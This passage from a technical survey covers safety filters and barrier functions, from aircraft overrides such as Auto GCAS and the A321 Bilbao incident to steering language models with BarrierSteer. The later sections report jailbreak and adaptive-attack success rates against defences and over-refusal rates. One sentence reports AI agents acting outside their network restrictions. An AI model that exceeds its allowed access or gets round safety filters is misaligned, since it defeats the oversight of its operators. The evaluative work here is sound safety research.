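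The filter can correct a movement command from a vision-language-action model like any other. But it needs the positions of people and objects as numbers, and the model works from images. The designer therefore has to add a separate perception system, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that system's estimates are.

Training a policy to respect the constraint directly from images would avoid this, but results so far are poor. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on camera images in CRAX. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods, including the unconstrained one, learned anything useful. On the other three, every method earned less reward than with direct measurements of the state, and the constrained methods did not reliably stay within the cost limit.

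## Automatic overrides in service on aircraft and machines

Aircraft and industrial machines have had automatic overrides for decades. Their use has revealed faults that theorems and simulations tend to leave out, such as frozen sensors and mistakes in repair instructions. Most of these overrides supervise people or conventional software. Among the cases below, only the X-62A, an experimental fighter, definitely flew with learned agents under such an override. The cases are too few to estimate a failure rate from, especially since most became known because something unusual happened.

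### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

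The system uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. It keeps predicting the path the jet would follow if it started its escape manoeuvre now. The pilot stays in control as long as that path clears the ground. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the path touches the terrain profile, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear. The pilot then gets control back. This is a backup policy like those discussed earlier, with a fixed recovery manoeuvre as the backup, but it involves no learned agent.

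A more violent recovery manoeuvre leaves the pilot in control for longer because it needs less height. A jet diving at 200 metres per second at an angle of 60 degrees loses 173 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright and then pulls 5 g at constant speed, it needs about 650 metres to level off. With a gentler pull of 3 g it would need about 1,080 metres, so the system would have to take over roughly 2.5 seconds earlier.

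Pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The developers ranked their requirements in a strict order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. Waiting until the last moment to intervene serves the second requirement, since an alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, but it leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

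Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below about 0.2 per cent. But the tests could not include every kind of emergency, and recoveries on the same flight are unlikely to be independent.

AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, the cause of three quarters of F-16 deaths. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but a count of successes can't show how often it failed or took over unnecessarily.

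Counting saves also takes judgement, because someone has to estimate whether the pilot would have recovered alone. The F-22 has a different version of the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, is sure of only one.

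### Run-time assurance

Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as an example of *run-time assurance*, which splits a control system into a primary controller that performs the task and a simpler mechanism that changes unsafe commands. The primary controller can be a pilot, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network.

One design, the *Simplex architecture*, switches to a backup controller when the primary one becomes unsafe, much as Auto GCAS does. Another, the *active set invariance filter*, is the barrier-based safety filter described in earlier sections.

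The two designs would act at different times on the diving jet. Let h be its height above the ground minus the 650 metres it needs to recover. A switching system acts when h reaches zero. A barrier filter acts once h is falling faster than αh per second. In a steady dive, the filter acts 1/α seconds before the switching system would, or two seconds before if α is 0.5 per second. Acting earlier lets the filter correct the pilot gently, but it also interferes with some dives that the pilot would have ended safely.

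Run-time assurance is attractive for learned agents because nobody can test them enough. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence through flying alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, and a software change could mean starting again. A separate override is simpler to verify and doesn't need a new safety argument when engineers retrain the agent. However, Hobbs and colleagues say that an override should add to confidence in the primary controller, not substitute for that confidence.

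### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA (2023), the US military's agency for advanced research, reported on the first flights in which learned agents controlled it. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot on board could take over. DARPA's programme manager said the team had no major issues but saw some differences from simulation.

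The agents later fought a crewed F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, so the safety pilot had very little time to correct a mistake.

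Safeguards beyond the agents' training helped enforce the flight limits. The Air Current, a trade publication, describes a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run learned models but left the core of this system unchanged. The teams also had rules for breaking off a fight. One was a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers.

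Shield AI calls "near-zero safety violations" a top priority, but neither it nor DARPA reports how many occurred. Edwards Air Force Base concludes that the dogfights proved that such AI can be used safely in aviation. They are good evidence that it can be under close supervision, but they reveal little about how often an agent would break a limit. Even if none of the 21 test flights included a violation, the results would be compatible with a violation rate of up to about 13 per cent per flight.

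The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Such rapid change would be hard to justify if the safety case depended on the agent, and much easier if the safety case depended on limits that stay the same from flight to flight. But it also makes an early flight weak evidence about the software in a later one.

In a newer programme with a similar arrangement, six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base fly with autonomy software on top of unchanged core avionics, according to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026). A human pilot handles take-off and can override the software at any time.

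### A barrier function in flight

In September 2024, the X-62A also carried a filter based on barrier functions, but a human pilot flew it instead of a learned agent. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe five flights with 14 tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. As far as they know, nobody had used such a filter on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

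Their filter predicts what would happen if the jet began a level 180-degree turn. It sets h to the smallest safety margin along that predicted path, provided that the jet can complete the turn. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_turn, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

The command is entirely the turn at h = 0, an equal mixture of the turn and the pilot's command at h = 0.69/β, and 95 per cent the pilot's at h = 3/β. A quadratic program would find the allowed command closest to the pilot's, which the mixture generally is not. But calculating the mixture doesn't require the slope of h, which takes a lot of computation for a model with eight state variables.

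The jet stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and in other tests it stayed out of a forbidden area. Singletary and colleagues write that the filter enforced the constraints in all tests, but they measured loads that exceeded the jet's 4 g limit by fractions of a g. They had limited only the commanded load, assuming that the real load would follow it with a simple lag, but the aircraft responded in a more complicated way and overshot. The violations were harmless, and a small extra margin would probably have prevented them, but the limit was not hard in the sense of the theorem.

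Other problems came from the same simplifications and design choices. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed as control shifted between the pilot and the filter. Near the floor, the filter began to act earlier than necessary. In some tests the jet also lost speed rapidly. None of the constraints covered this, because the model represented the jet as a point with zero angle of attack and left out changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch.

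### The A321 near Bilbao

An override can cause an emergency if its sensors are wrong. The Airbus A321, an airliner with no learned components in its flight controls, has a protection against stalling, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack). Once the measured angle passes a threshold called AlphaProt, the pilot uses the sidestick to set the angle of attack that the computers aim for. They aim for AlphaProt if the pilot releases the stick, and for a slightly larger angle, AlphaMax, if the pilot pulls it fully back. The pilot can't request more than AlphaMax. Both limits fall as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises.

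On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people on board. During the climb, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors stuck at about 4.5 degrees, according to an interim report by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). This had no immediate effect, but by the time the aircraft approached 31,000 feet, the AlphaProt threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the stuck reading.

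The co-pilot noticed odd speed indications and switched off the autopilot. The protection activated at once and lowered the nose. He pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot went off, the commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

For most of the next hour, the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level. The crew exchanged messages with technicians on the ground, who concluded that two sensors might have frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off one of the units that process the sensor data. The flight computers changed to a mode without this protection, and the crew could release the stick. The aircraft landed safely about two hours after take-off, with no injuries or damage.

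The computers had a check for faulty sensors, but it rejected the only one that worked. The check compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any reading that was too far from it. If two sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5, the average is 3.5. The working sensor is then off by 2 degrees and the stuck ones by 1. Whenever two sensors stick at the same value, the correct reading is twice as far from the average as the stuck readings are.

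The descent can also reinforce itself, because the aircraft speeds up as the nose drops and both limits then fall further. *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), from the European aviation safety agency EASA, warns that in the worst case even full backward stick cannot stop the nose from dropping. Under the control rule, this happens once AlphaMax is below the stuck reading of 4.5 degrees, because even the largest angle the pilot can request is then smaller than the one the computers register.

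A wider safety margin against stalling would not have helped, because the protection would have acted at a smaller measured angle and so intervened sooner. Measurement-robust barriers, described earlier, assume a known limit on the sensor error, but the error of a stuck sensor changes with the true angle. The protection also had no constraint against losing altitude, since it guarded only against stalling.

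The investigators found no contamination, damage or defects in the sensors that would explain the blockage. Airbus concluded from the flight data that the sensors had frozen at an outside temperature of −35 °C. EASA found that this type of sensor seemed more susceptible to bad conditions than a newer one, and ordered airlines to replace the two main sensors on affected aircraft.

Airbus and EASA already knew about this kind of failure. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2014-0103* (2014), issued six months before the A321 event, concerns an A330 on which all three sensors had blocked. The suspected cause was the conical plates around the sensors, so airlines had to replace them with flat ones. Mistakes in the installation instructions then caused slight errors in the measured angle on several aircraft. The A321 already had flat plates when its sensors blocked. Replacing the plates had not changed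 the control logic, which still accepted the readings of two sensors if they agreed.

Airbus' *Overspeed event with crew take-over and OEB49 application* describes a better repair. New software rejects blocked sensors even if several of them agree, and a separate "watchdog" disables the automatic protection at high speed if its activation doesn't fit the aircraft's behaviour.

Airbus counts two undue activations in the 31 years since it introduced fly-by-wire aircraft. The A321 event is the only one with flat plates in more than 300 million flight hours. That is about 3 per billion hours, but with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 19 per billion.

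Until the software was ready, crews had an emergency procedure for switching off two of the three data units. Airbus knows of six cases in which crews used it when they shouldn't have, and none in which a crew used it correctly. In one case, an A340 briefly exceeded its speed limit after the tailwind dropped. The crew disconnected the autopilot, pulled up and applied the procedure, which disabled the stall protection and the automatic thrust. The aircraft climbed for 32 seconds with its engines idling until the stall warning sounded. The crew recovered and landed safely. A way to switch off a hard constraint protects people when the constraint is wrong, but in the known cases crews used it only when the constraint was right or already off.

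### Stopping an arm and stopping a walking robot

Industrial robots use a simpler override, which is to stop. Some stops cut power to the motors immediately, while others brake first and then cut power, or brake and keep the motors on to hold position. Manufacturers certify these functions separately from the motion-planning software, so a fault in that software shouldn't prevent a stop. Engineers must still calculate how far away a sensor has to detect a person. If someone approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the sensor has to detect them at least 0.8 metres before they reach the arm's path.

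Stopping a robot arm works as an override because the arm's brakes can usually hold it at rest without a working controller. The stationary states therefore form a safe set. Exceptions include an arm that has trapped someone and a gripper that drops its load when it loses power.

A walking robot in mid-stride cannot immediately reach such a state. If it loses power it falls, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. To stop without falling, it may need another step or two, which requires power, balance sensors and a working controller, which is a learned policy on a humanoid like the one in the CBF-RL experiments.

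The International Organization for Standardization has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Its joint technical report with the International Electrotechnical Commission on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), distinguishes between a conventional safety function that supervises AI-controlled equipment and one that contains AI. An arm with a certified stop needs only conventional supervision, even if a neural network plans its movements. But if a walking robot needs its learned policy to stay upright during an emergency stop, the safety function contains AI, and engineers have to verify the policy too.

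Network restrictions on software agents are often meant to be just as absolute, but in 2026 OpenAI reported cases of its AI agents acting outside them.

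## Experiments on language models and other generative models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one and adds it to the text. This loop has a state, an action and dynamics, so a barrier function can in principle constrain it. The failure set is difficult to define because nobody can write a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text. A trained classifier has to replace the formula, so every guarantee for generated text depends on that classifier.

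The methods differ mainly in what they treat as the state. In the table, a *hidden state* is the vector of internal activations the model computes at each token.

| Method | State | Action | Dynamics | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token filter | The text so far | The next token | Adding the token to the text | Texts with an acceptable classifier score |
| First-token control | Representations of all tokens inside the model | A change to the first token's representation | The model's layers, treated as continuous motion | States where the last token has a low toxicity score |
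| Hidden-state steering | The hidden state at one layer | A change to that hidden state | The state moves exactly as the action dictates | Hidden states that a trained network scores as safe |

A language model can usually stop or refuse while its text is still harmless, so it has fewer states than a car, and hardly any overall, from which a violation is unavoidable. This holds only for constraints that a refusal satisfies. A model required to write cheerful text, for example, can't comply by refusing.

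### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, place a filter between the model's probabilities and the sampler. Let h(x) be a classifier's score for the text x, with h ≥ 0 for acceptable text. The filter allows a token only if the longer text x′ satisfies

h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x),

where α lies between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition for agents that act in steps, with β = 1 − α. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one.

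They applied the filter to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3 to produce positive text. A smaller language model trained to classify sentiment gives each text a positive, a neutral and a negative score that add up to one, and h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. If the scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, h is 0.5. The next text must then have an h of at least 0.35 with α = 0.3, or at least 0.1 with α = 0.8. With α = 1, the filter becomes a plain blacklist, which accepts any text whose h is zero or more.

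Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and would bring the score to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.3, the filter removes the most likely token and raises the probabilities of the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that this is the smallest change to the model's probabilities, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, that leaves only allowed tokens. It corresponds to picking the nearest allowed action on a robot. In the 2024 experiments, the barrier filter completed the task with fewer interventions.

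This filter avoids several problems that arise with robots. Its dynamics are known exactly, because adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text. The filter also reads the state without error, and the state does not change between steps. If the prompt has a score of zero or more and an allowed token always exists, no later text can have a negative score.

But a non-negative score doesn't guarantee that the text is acceptable. The sentiment model was trained on complete texts, and Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that it may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". Some acceptable texts also begin in ways that seem unacceptable. One of their examples starts with a denial that someone will be a good researcher and ends with the explanation that they already are one. A filter that scores every fragment may block this sentence at the denial. The 2025 paper therefore adds a version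 of the filter that looks several tokens ahead.

A step may also have no allowed token, which is the same problem as a quadratic program without a solution. The published algorithm checks tokens from most to least likely until it has found a fixed number of allowed ones, and it has no rule for what to do if the vocabulary contains too few. Each check requires another run of the classifier, so a step is slow when the likely tokens all fail.

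The 2025 paper mentions that a designer can relax the constraint by requiring each token to satisfy it only with some probability. But if each token independently has a 99 per cent chance of satisfying the constraint, a 500-token text has only a 0.7 per cent chance of satisfying it throughout.

A text system can also undo a step, as long as the user has not seen the text yet. *RBCBF*, a 2026 conference paper, treats a violation at the end of a text as the result of risk that built up along the way. Its method goes back to an earlier token and adjusts the probabilities from there. A car's filter cannot undo a step, so a text system has an advantage if it checks its output before showing it.

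### Controlling the first token

*Transformers*, the networks behind current language models, consist of successive layers that update each token's representation using those of the other tokens. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025) replaces the layers with a continuous process in which depth in the network corresponds to time. The controller may change only the first token's representation. According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), this amounts in practice to adding one token in front of every prompt.

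The toxicity score depends on the last token. Changing the first token affects the score only by changing how the last token moves. The barrier function therefore has relative degree two, like the distance between a car and a wall when the control is the car's acceleration. The main theorem is that, under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier gives a valid control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights.

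This result is weaker than it appears because, as Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, it holds for each state separately. The exceptional weights may differ from state to state, so an engineer still has to check a particular trained model throughout the region where it will operate. The theory also allows actions of any size, and the required correction grows without limit as the classifier's score flattens.

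Singh and colleagues also object that a barrier filter lets the score come arbitrarily close to the toxicity limit. Let h be the limit minus the toxicity score, and let ε be the margin the designer wants to keep. They use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, for example

V = log(h/(h − ε)),

which goes to infinity as h falls to ε. Their filter makes V move towards the value it has at a chosen clearance h_c, larger than ε. With their settings of ε = 0.1 and h_c = 0.3, h must rise at a rate of about 0.12 when it is 0.2. An ordinary barrier with α = 1 would let it fall at a rate of 0.2. They prove that h never drops below h_c or its starting value, whichever is smaller, as long as the system stays in the region that the engineer has checked.

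The guarantee also holds only for some prompts. If h starts below the target clearance, it must already be rising fast enough before the filter acts. A prompt that drives the model quickly towards toxic text may violate this condition, and an attacker would look for such prompts.

The experiment used a model with two tokens whose representations were points on a circle. Toxicity was one minus the cosine of the last token's angle from a fixed safe direction. With a toxicity limit of 0.5, the token had to stay within 60 degrees of that direction, or about 53 degrees to keep the margin. In 150 runs without disturbances, the token never crossed the 60-degree limit with either filter. The smallest h in each run had a median of 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary one.

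Two of the 150 runs still broke the margin that the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues think this may have happened because the theorem assumes continuous control while the simulation updates the action in steps, but they didn't test this. The new filter also used 56 times as much control effort. When an adversary disturbed the action by up to 0.1, the token crossed the toxicity limit in 18 per cent of runs, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary filter. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the figures were 65 and 78 per cent.

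These are useful tests of the mathematics, but they are not evidence about a working language model. The continuous model leaves out the separate layers, the sampling of tokens and the rule that a token can use only the tokens before it. Singh and colleagues also make no claims about deployed models.

### Learning a barrier on hidden states

Hidden states are attractive to monitor because the model already computes them, whereas a classifier that reads the text is often a second language model. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states in a method called BarrierSteer, the most extensively tested barrier method for language models covered here.

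Tran and colleagues build on earlier methods of this kind. SaP learns linear constraints that together enclose a safe region with flat faces. When a hidden state falls outside this region, SaP searches for a nearby state that meets the constraints, taking 100 small optimisation steps per token by default. BRT-Align applies reachability to hidden states. It learns a safety value for each state and tries small changes to find one that leads away from unsafe regions. BarrierSteer replaces SaP's flat faces with curved ones and its search with a formula.

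The training data come from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and methods for getting models to fulfil them. Tran and colleagues ran nine attack methods on 320 harmful requests and had a classifier label each response as safe or unsafe. They then gave every token's hidden state the label of the whole response. This produced about 2.75 million labelled hidden states for each language model, all from layer 20.

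They trained four networks b₁ to b₄ per model. A hidden state z counts as safe only if all four outputs are at least zero. The loss has two kinds of terms:

- for each safe state and each network, max(0, −b_k(z));
- for each unsafe state, max(0, ε + the smallest b_k(z)).

If the outputs are 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8, a state labeled safe adds 0.1 to the loss. If the state is labeled unsafe and ε = 0.3, it adds 0.2, because the smallest output, −0.1, is 0.2 above −ε.

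Unlike the loss for neural barriers described earlier, this loss has no term for the barrier condition. It trains the networks as classifiers, and nothing in their training concerns how hidden states change from one token to the next.

The opening words of an unsafe response are also labelled unsafe, so the networks learn to recognise states from which this model tends to go on to a harmful answer. The viability kernel would include most of those states, because the model could still refuse. Detecting these states early lets a filter intervene before the harmful part begins.

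### One corrective step per token

When any network's output is negative, BarrierSteer corrects the hidden state. Let z_t be the state at the current token and z_(t−1) the state at the previous one, and let b be a single barrier. The model's own movement is z_t − z_(t−1). BarrierSteer finds the movement u that solves

minimise ‖u − (z_t − z_(t−1))‖² over u, subject to ∇b(z_t)·u + α·b(z_t) ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the slope of b. It then replaces z_t with z_(t−1) + u. This is the usual quadratic program of a safety filter, and with one constraint the solution is the formula given earlier.

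Suppose b changes by 1 for each unit of movement in some direction, and α is 0.1. The previous state had b = 2 and the new one has b = −3. The condition requires a movement of at least +0.3, so the corrected state has b = 2.3 and is safe. If the previous state had b = −2, the same correction would give b = −1.7, which is still unsafe. If b rises from −10 to −3 without correction, the movement already satisfies the condition, so BarrierSteer leaves b at −3.

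For the car, a larger α made the filter act later. BarrierSteer intervenes only outside the safe set, where a larger α requires a faster return, so increasing α strengthens the steering. With α = 1, the state that went from −2 to −3 would end at +1.

### What the guarantee covers

Tran and colleagues prove that their update satisfies the barrier condition. They conclude that the safe set is locally forward invariant and that states outside it converge to it exponentially. The proof assumes that the controller directly sets the hidden state's velocity, ż = u, with no drift term and no limit on u.

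This assumption removes most of the difficulty of finding a barrier function. If a driver could place the car anywhere, even the distance to the wall would be a valid barrier function. Similarly, any smooth function whose slope is never zero is a valid barrier function for ż = u. The condition then amounts to a one-step correction towards a learned boundary.

The real hidden state does not move this way. In a standard transformer, the layer-20 state at the next token depends on the text and on the layers below, which the correction doesn't change, so the correction can affect the next monitored state only by changing which token the model picks. The harmful request in the prompt still influences the state at every step.

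BarrierSteer also does nothing while all four outputs are at least zero. It is a recovery mechanism that pushes the state back after it has left the safe set, whereas an ordinary barrier filter already acts inside the set.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee and that one step may not bring the state into the safe set. Even a state inside the learned safe set can lead to harmful text, because the remaining layers and the sampler still act on it. The guarantee applies to the learned barrier, not the text, and the case for BarrierSteer rests on its experimental results.

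### Known and adaptive attacks

The main tests applied the nine attack methods used in training to 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data. An *adaptive attack*, which the training data did not include, searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The table gives attack success rates, the share of adversarial prompts that produce harmful output. Results for the two defences are averages over repeated training runs.

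| Model | Nine known attacks: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

BarrierSteer clearly works better than SaP against known attacks. Part of the reason may be that the same classifier labelled the training responses and evaluated the final ones. If that classifier misses some kind of harm, the barrier learns to miss it too, and the test doesn't reveal it. The measure also counts any response the classifier doesn't label harmful as a success for the defence, whether it is a clear refusal or nonsense.

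The adaptive attack is the better test of a veto, because a real attacker can adjust to the defence. The improvements on Ministral, Llama and Qwen are large. The evidence on Gemma is weak, because the 53 per cent result has a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. Two other Gemma experiments in the paper, which used a different steering strength but were identical to each other, gave 64 and 54 per cent.

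A designer would have to tune the steering strength α for each model, because none of the values tested works well on all four. The paper's text gives α = 0.01 for the main results, but its detailed tables show that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama come from α = 0.1. With 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeds on Gemma 73 per cent of the time, more often than with no defence, and on Ministral 61 per cent of the time. Using 0.1 for Qwen would lower the attack's success rate on Qwen to 13 per cent, but the model would then refuse 60 per cent of harmless prompts.

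Tran and colleagues measured this *over-refusal* with XSTest, whose harmless prompts superficially resemble harmful ones. Qwen refuses 28 per cent of them without any defence and 29 per cent at α = 0.01. At α = 1 the known attacks never succeed, but Qwen refuses 77 per cent of the harmless prompts, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falls from 56 to 38 per cent.

The paper claims that BarrierSteer preserves the models' abilities, and in the main results this is mostly true. The exception is Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which falls from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent, so the steered model solves about half as many problems. The steering strength is probably not the cause, because the score is also 13.0 per cent at a tenth of that strength. SaP and two simpler methods that edit hidden states along a fixed direction give similar scores, between 12.4 and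 13.1 per cent, so the cause may be something the methods share, perhaps the way the experiment runs them.

Simpler defences sometimes matched or beat BarrierSteer against the adaptive attack. Adding text to Llama's prompts that reminded it to be responsible reduced the attack's success rate to 2 per cent, the same as BarrierSteer, but Llama then refused 68 per cent of harmless prompts instead of 43. On Gemma, removing a single direction from the hidden states reduced the success rate to 32 per cent, compared with 53 for BarrierSteer, but also lowered the GSM8K score from 74 to 50 per cent.

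To test whether detecting unsafe states is enough, Tran and colleagues used the learned barrier only to trigger the fixed-direction methods. On Gemma, known attacks then succeeded 18 and 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0 for BarrierSteer. This is good evidence that the direction and size of the correction matter. But the comparison omits the simplest use of a detector, which is to stop the response and return a refusal. That would need no steering, so it would be the natural baseline for judging whether steering is worthwhile.

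BarrierSteer makes corrections much faster than SaP, taking 2.4 milliseconds per token compared with 191. Generating a set of responses with Qwen took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

### Merging many barriers

A designer may want separate barriers for different harms, such as fraud and violence, and add new ones later. BarrierSteer merges the barriers b₁ to b_K into a single function

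B = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K)),

where κ is a positive constant. B is never larger than the smallest of the barriers, so B ≥ 0 implies that all of them are at least zero. With a large κ, B is close to the smallest one. For two barriers with values of 0.5 and 0.2, κ = 100 gives B = 0.2. With κ = 1, B is −0.35, so the merged barrier reports a violation although both conditions hold.

Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm and tested them on Qwen. Without a defence, 22.8 per cent of responses were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 per cent on average over all categories, so a barrier trained on one harm also helps against others. Merging the barriers into one reduced it to 0.9 per cent.

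The merged result used κ = 0.01, which makes B roughly the average of the 14 barriers minus 264. Training only requires the barriers to be at least zero on safe states. Unless the barrier values run into the hundreds, B is therefore far below zero everywhere, and each correction is very strong. Tran and colleagues attribute the benefit of a small κ to taking more categories into account. Both effects may contribute, but the strength of the corrections is a serious alternative explanation. In their test on Gemma, reducing κ from 100 to 1 lowered the MMLU score from 71 to 44 per cent.

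Enforcing all 14 constraints separately in a quadratic program, which avoids this offset, gave a harmful rate of 1.8 per cent. Enforcing only the two most violated constraints gave 10.6 per cent, worse than any single barrier. With κ = 5, the merged barrier gave 9.0 per cent, also worse than the average single barrier, so merging barriers evidently doesn't automatically combine their benefits.

These experiments also used α = 1, the strength at which Qwen refused 77 per cent of harmless prompts with its other barriers. The results for the 14 categories don't include a refusal rate, so the low rate of harmful responses could have come from a model that refuses nearly everything.

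### Vetoes taught in training

According to Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, the model can always satisfy all its hard constraints at once by refusing, because they restrict only Claude's own actions. If they also required Claude to prevent harm by others, two of them could conflict, as the barriers did for the drone between two stations.

This is a sound way to write a set of vetoes because it ensures that an allowed action exists, but it works best for single answers. An agent that has already moved half of a company's files to a new server may do damage by stopping, much as a walking robot falls if it loses power. Even when an allowed action exists, a trained model may not pick it, because the model has only learned to behave as if the rule applied, whereas a filter checks each action against the rule.

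The four models used to test BarrierSteer had all received safety training from their developers. Without BarrierSteer, known attacks still succeeded on 6 to 51 per cent of attempts, and an adaptive attack succeeded on 62 to 74 per cent. These are small models, and their results don't establish how often Claude breaks its constraints.

More training does not necessarily prevent attacks. Tran and colleagues also tested Circuit Breaker, which retrains a model so that its hidden states on harmful answers no longer resemble the original model's. It reduced the success rate of known attacks on Ministral from 51 to 30 per cent, but made no difference on Qwen. The adaptive attack still succeeded on 49 to 68 per cent of attempts across the four models.

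### Constraints on the finished output

Many generators of images and robot paths start with random noise and refine it step by step. HardFlow, a 2026 method from MIT, constrains only the final output of such a generator.

This is reasonable when nobody uses the intermediate results. Suppose a generator plans a path for a robot around a wall. A half-refined path that crosses the wall does no harm, because the robot drives only the finished one. Constraining every step would exclude refinements that pass through a bad path on the way to a good one, just as a token filter may block the sentence about the researcher. A chatbot that displays each word as it generates it has to apply its constraint at every step, unless it holds the text back until the end.

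A path is also easier to check than a text. The designer can describe the wall with a formula and test the finished path against it before the robot moves. If the path fails, the robot can wait while the generator produces another.
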